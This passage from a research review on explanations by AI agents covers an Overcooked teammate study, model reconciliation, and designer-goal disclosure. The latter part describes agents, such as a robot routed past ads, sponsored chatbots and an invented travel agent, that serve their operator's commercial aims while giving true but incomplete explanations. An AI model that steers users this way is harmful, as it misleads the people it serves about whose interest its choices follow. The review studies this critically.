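Results about one-off advice may not carry over to tasks like cooking, where the value of each action depends on what follows. Baier, Keane and colleagues point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that explaining a sequence of decisions raises problems that don't arise with a single decision. The closest recent experiment to the restaurant study is Fernandes and Sardinha's *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), in which 38 people played Overcooked, a cooking game, with an agent as their teammate.

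The agent had an upper policy that chose among twelve tasks, such as picking up an onion or serving the soup, and lower policies that carried them out. It announced its current task at most once every six seconds, for example when the player was in its way or it had just switched tasks. One group read these messages on the screen, another heard them, and a third received none. Everyone played four 80-second games.

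| | No messages | Text | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of players | 14 | 14 | 10 |
| Average score | 125.0 | 112.9 | 116.0 |
| Average improvement from one game to the next | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Felt bond with the agent (1 to 7) | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

The messages did not significantly change players' scores (p = 0.136) or how fast they improved (p = 0.087). Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the agent, which would fit the training effect in the restaurant study. But going by the averages in the table, scores rose from about 118 to 132 without messages, from 101 to 125 with text and from 99 to 133 with speech. The groups with messages improved faster because they started lower, and only the speech group caught up. The messages may have distracted players in the first game, or their lower starting scores may have been due to chance.

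Trust did not differ significantly between the groups either, though the study measured it with only two questions, and the answers were inconsistent. The spoken messages weakened the bond players felt with the agent (p = 0.003). Fernandes and Sardinha think speech led players to expect a partner who would do what it had announced. The upper policy chooses again at every step, so an announcement can be true when the agent makes it and out of date a moment later. One player noticed that the agent kept announcing one task and then doing another, and began watching what it did instead of reading its messages.

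So these results neither support nor contradict the restaurant study. The agent was a teammate and gave no advice that players could accept or reject. Some players in the text group overlooked the messages for most of the experiment. Experience may matter too, since most of these players were regular gamers. According to Fernandes and Sardinha, Paleja and colleagues found in Minecraft that novices played better when an agent reported what it was doing, while explanations made experts play worse. Das and colleagues tested only novices.

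### Accepting more advice or choosing better

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) shows why experimenters should count responses to good and bad advice separately. Participants received AI advice that was correct 75% of the time. Some also saw explanations, separate advice for each type of input, or both. They responded appropriately in 61.8% of cases with the plainest version and 66.9% with the fullest. The higher score may not mean better judgement, because someone who accepted all the advice without thinking would have scored 75%.

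Over the whole experiment, people rejected 39% of the incorrect advice and 28% of the correct advice. The richer versions changed how often people followed the AI, but did not help them distinguish correct from incorrect advice. If an AI system is usually right, accepting more of its advice raises the overall score. The task did not involve a sequence of actions, so these results do not refute the restaurant study. Players in that study avoided more of the poor advice and followed about as much of the good advice, which is a more useful pattern.

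### What a counterfactual could add to the advice

Molly's explanations gave a sub-goal but not what she would have recommended under a different one. Das and colleagues leave contrastive questions to future work. A sub-goal counterfactual could be more useful from an adviser than from a robot that has already acted, because the user can still carry out the alternative. For example, Molly might say, "Cut up the chicken, to make the quesadilla. If you were making the sushi next, I would recommend filling a pot with water."

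Players who rejected a poor recommendation had to find a better action themselves. The study counted the poor advice as avoided even if they then did something equally wasteful. With the counterfactual, a player who disagreed about which meal to make next would also know how to begin the other one.

The counterfactual would not help with the dirty pot, where the sub-goal was right and only the action was wrong. The player would instead need to ask why Molly recommended washing the dirty pot rather than using the clean one. The counterfactual would also come from the same faulty planner as the original advice, so the alternative action could be wrong too.

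## An agent that also serves its designer's goals

The adviser in the restaurant game was sometimes wrong, but nobody benefited from its mistakes. But companies that build agents often want something from the people who use them. A shopping assistant may look for products its user will like, while its maker wants the user to spend more. The assistant can then state its sub-goal truthfully without saying whose interest that sub-goal serves.

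*Who Am I Dealing With?* (Caglar, Sreedharan and Vered, 2025) proposes explanations that include the designer's goals. In the paper's tests, participants who learned what the designer wanted trusted both the robot and the designer more, a result the paper calls counterintuitive.

### Correcting the user's picture of the task

The method builds on model reconciliation, introduced in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017). A robot's planner uses a model of the task that includes the starting situation, the goal, and the requirements, effects and cost of each action. The user's model may be different, so the robot's best plan may look wasteful or pointless to them. In model reconciliation, an explanation is a set of corrections to the user's model that makes the plan look optimal.

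Their example is a robot called Fetch that has to carry a block to another place. It picks up the block, tucks in its arm, moves and puts the block down. The user doesn't know that the robot can topple if it moves with its arm out, so tucking looks like a wasted step. Telling the user that moving requires a tucked arm is enough to correct this.

Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation complete if, in the corrected model,

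cost of the robot's plan = cost of the cheapest possible plan

The shortest complete explanation includes only the differences it needs. For example, Fetch must also crouch before moving, but the explanation needn't mention this because tucking the arm lowers its body anyway.

Because of that omission, true information can later undo the explanation. If the user learns that moving requires crouching, but not that tucking satisfies this requirement, the robot's plan will seem to lack a step. An explanation is called monotonic if no further correction can undo it, and the shortest complete explanation is not always monotonic.

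Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the robot has the user's full model and that the user can plan as well as the robot can. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls the first assumption unrealistic for assistive robots because people can't be expected to write down everything they believe. Its system instead uses a language model to predict, from the user's question, how the user's model differs from the robot's.

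### Adding the designer

In Caglar and colleagues' example, a robot has to reach a flag in as few actions as possible, and a human operator chooses its route. The designer wants the robot to pass some advertisements so the operator sees them, so the designer starts the robot facing left and places boxes that make the middle route too narrow for it. The route past the ads is now among the shortest the robot can take, so the robot recommends it.

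Passing the ads is neither a goal nor a sub-goal of this robot. If the robot explains that it is avoiding the middle route because it is too wide to fit through the gap, the explanation is both true and faithful, and rerunning its planner would confirm it. The designer's influence is in the starting situation, which the rerun keeps fixed.

The full explanation has three parts, and each has to pass a test.

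| Part | What it tells the user | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Robot explanation | Facts about the robot and its surroundings that the user has wrong | The recommended plan is now one of the cheapest. |
| Model update | Any further facts needed to see the designer's influence | Every cheapest plan now achieves the designer's goal. |
| Counterfactual | Something the designer could have arranged differently | At least one cheapest plan no longer achieves the designer's goal. |

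The first part of the explanation is that the robot is wide and can only pass through wide spaces. The counterfactual is that it would have taken the middle route if the designer had not placed the boxes. This is a world counterfactual, because the robot's goal stays the same. The test supports a slightly weaker claim than the wording suggests, because if two routes are equally good for the robot and only one avoids the ads, it could have avoided them but might not have.

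The algorithm starts with an empty explanation and runs the three tests. If any fails, it tries every explanation with one fact, then every explanation with two, and so on. It looks for counterfactuals only once the first two parts pass. Because it tries shorter explanations first, it returns the shortest valid one, if one exists.

Caglar and colleagues show that the first two parts always exist, since in the worst case one could tell the user the whole model. The counterfactual may not exist, because if every route to the flag had passed an ad from the beginning, the designer would have had nothing to rearrange. The robot explanation can also be longer than ordinary model reconciliation would require, and the whole explanation is not necessarily monotonic.

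The algorithm was run on 20 standard planning problems, each with three versions of the user's model. For each problem, ordinary model reconciliation took less than half a second on average, and the new method took between 8 and 76 seconds. The designer's part added only one or two facts.

A designer with something to hide is unlikely to supply this explanation, so Caglar and colleagues expect an outside program, working for the user, to produce it. The program needs a guess at the designer's goal and a list of what the designer could have changed. It can show that the arrangement serves the supposed goal, but not that anybody intended it. In the 20 test problems, for example, the "designer's goals" were picked at random from the facts that the robot's plan brought about, and the algorithm found an explanation for each of them. A suspicious user could therefore get an equally valid explanation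 even if the designer had planned nothing of the kind.

### People who helped the designer

For the user study, Caglar and colleagues recruited 120 people online and divided them equally into three groups. One group received no explanations, another received robot explanations, and the third received both robot and designer explanations. In each of six scenarios, a robot recommended a route past ads, and the participant either accepted it or chose another. In three scenarios, the only alternative was an ad-free route. The other three also had a route that the robot couldn't complete.

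The designer explanation for the narrow passage included the designer's goal, which was for the robot to pass the ads, and the designer's methods, which were turning the robot to the left and placing the boxes. It didn't include what the robot would have done otherwise, so the study tested disclosure of the goal and methods but not of the counterfactual.

The researchers told participants to get the robot to its goal safely. Participants earned a fixed sum, so the researchers reasoned that they would also want to finish quickly. Each ad took three or four seconds, so the researchers treated the ad-free route as the correct choice.

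| Route chosen | Robot explanation | Robot and designer explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Two routes: ad-free | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| Two routes: past the ads | 44.2% | 81.7% |
| Three routes: ad-free | 35.0% | 9.2% |
| Three routes: past the ads | 40.8% | 59.9% |
| Three routes: impassable | 24.2% | 30.9% |

People who learned that the designer wanted them to see ads were far more likely to choose the route with ads. The group without explanations avoided ads at a rate between those of the other two groups, but chose the impassable route most often (45.8%). The gap between the two explanation groups would be statistically significant even if everyone had made the same choice in all three scenarios of the same kind, leaving only 40 independent choices per group.

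The trust ratings, on a scale where 1 is the highest, moved in the same direction.

| | No explanation | Robot | Robot and designer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| Trust in the designer | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

Caglar and colleagues report that participants given both explanations trusted the robot significantly more than those given none (p = 0.003), but not significantly more than those given only the robot explanation (p = 0.07). Participants given both also trusted the designer significantly more than either other group did (p < 0.03).

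These p-values look too small. With the published averages and standard deviations, an ordinary test on 40 people per group would give about 0.2 for the first one. Treating each person's six ratings as if they came from six different people gives roughly 0.003. The rise in trust is therefore much less certain than the change in route.

The wording of the questions matters too. The doctoral thesis *Investigating the Applications of Model Reasoning for Human-Aware AI Systems* (Caglar, 2025) lists them. Participants rated how predictable the designer's choices were, how much they could count on the designer to do its job, and how much they trusted it overall. A designer who always wants ads seen is very predictable, but participants were not asked whether the designer cared about their interests. That kind of trust fell when the military guide in Kox and colleagues' experiment admitted to putting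 speed first.

The evidence on understanding comes from an open-ended question about which part of the explanations was most useful. People who received only robot explanations rarely mentioned the ads, and some who did were puzzled that the robot kept choosing them. People who received both kinds often described the designer's aim correctly. Satisfaction with the explanations did not differ significantly between the two groups. The participants were not asked to predict where a new designer would put the boxes.

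Caglar and colleagues conclude that the explanations worked so well that people tried to help the designer. One participant wrote that avoiding the ads would risk "failing the brief". Another couldn't tell whether the task was to avoid the ads or to see them. The designers in this study were the researchers, who also paid the participants, so participants could easily take a sentence about what the designer wanted as an instruction. Doing what the researchers seemed to want also took only a few seconds per ad. The result may be a poor guide to how customers react when they learn that a company is spending their own time or money. Caglar and colleagues suggest making the ads more burdensome and paying people for speed in later experiments.

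### A disclosure that lowered trust

*GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) found the opposite effect with a chatbot. The 179 participants used a version without ads, one that worked personalised product recommendations into its answers, or one that also displayed an advertising notice. People rated the answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than the ad-free ones. Those who saw the notice found the chatbot less trustworthy and more intrusive.

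In that experiment, the secret benefited the advertiser, and losing trust seems a reasonable response to learning it. But about half of the people shown the notice still didn't spot any ads, and very few clicked on it. Several people asked the chatbot about the ads instead, which suggests that an agent should be able to answer questions about its maker's interests.

The two studies differ in ways that could explain the conflict. The ads on the robot's routes were visible to everyone, while those in the chatbot's answers were mixed in with its advice. The chatbot also used what people had told it to choose what to sell them. Neither study can show whether trust became better calibrated, because in both the designer always wanted people to see ads.

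### Two true sentences

This invented example shows what a true account of a sub-goal can leave out. A user asks a travel agent, which is a piece of software, to arrange a weekend away by train. The agent starts with the hotel. It might give one or both of these explanations:

- "I am booking the hotel first."
- "My operator ranks hotels first because it earns more from them than from train tickets."

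Suppose both sentences are true. From the first, the user learns what the agent will do next and can be fairly confident that it hasn't forgotten the train. The second gives them no new reason to doubt that the agent can book a hotel, but less reason to assume that the order suits them. If the room is non-refundable and the trains are nearly full, they should check for seats before they let the agent pay. If rooms are scarce and trains are plentiful, the operator's order is also the best one for the user. The second sentence is therefore a reason to check the order of booking, not proof that the agent is working against the user.

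The counterfactual that would reveal the operator's interest is "If hotels had earned my operator nothing extra, I would have booked the train first." A sub-goal counterfactual, such as "If I had been booking the train, I would have opened the railway's website", wouldn't reveal it, because it is true whoever profits from the hotel. In the notation used earlier, the sub-goal counterfactual is L(s, g′) and the one about the operator's income is L(s, H′(s)), where H′ is the upper policy without the operator's bonus for hotels. Somebody with access to the agent could check the second counterfactual by removing the bonus and letting the upper level choose again. If the agent still started with the hotel, the operator's extra income from that order would not explain the agent's choice.

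Montese describes a ladder of intentions, which runs from the designer's intentions at the top to the executed action at the bottom, with each level causing the one below. An explanation can be true at any level, but whether it is sufficient depends on what the listener has to decide. Someone who wonders whether the travel agent is broken needs only its sub-goal, but someone about to pay needs to know why that sub-goal came first. The same goes for a taxi passenger whose detour saves the company fuel. Chakraborti and colleagues define completeness more narrowly. A complete explanation in their sense shows whether the plan is optimal for the goal in the model, but not who arranged the circumstances that made it optimal.

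### What the user can do about it

Disclosing the designer's goals lets people compare the agent's aims with their own, which they can't do if they hear only about its next step. It also makes the explanation longer, and Winikoff found that a full explanation can be worse than none. The designer's goals are worth including mainly when knowing them could change what the user does.

By definition, the counterfactual in Caglar and colleagues' method mentions only things that the designer controls. The operator can't remove the boxes. Caglar raises a related problem with model reconciliation in general, using the example of a robot that takes a detour because it can't open a locked door. The locked door explains the detour, but unlocking it won't change the robot's route, because the corridor behind it is dark and the robot can't navigate in the dark. Caglar's solution is to add the changes that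 would produce the route the user wanted, in this case unlocking the door and switching on the light. In a study with 90 people, the explanation alone, the list of changes alone and the two combined differed significantly in how clear and how actionable people found them, but not on the other measures, which included trust.

People who can't change an agent can still refuse its advice, as people in the route study could have done without risk to the robot. Some can also change how they ask. *Just Ask for a Table*, a test of sponsored recommendations in twelve language models (2026), found that a user instruction of about thirty tokens, or word fragments, removed the effect of sponsorship in every model. It did not do so for harmful sponsored products, so educating users is not a remedy for those.

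Without disclosure, people have little reason to take such precautions, and they may not notice any harm afterwards. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes a shopping task in which people chose an e-book and could then keep it or take a dollar instead. According to the summary in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), people chose randomly sponsored books substantially more often when a chatbot actively promoted them than when they had ordinary search placement. Yet people were not significantly less likely to prefer their book to the dollar. Operators can evidently influence people's choices for their own benefit without making them regret the purchase, so people's satisfaction is poor evidence that the agent was working for them.
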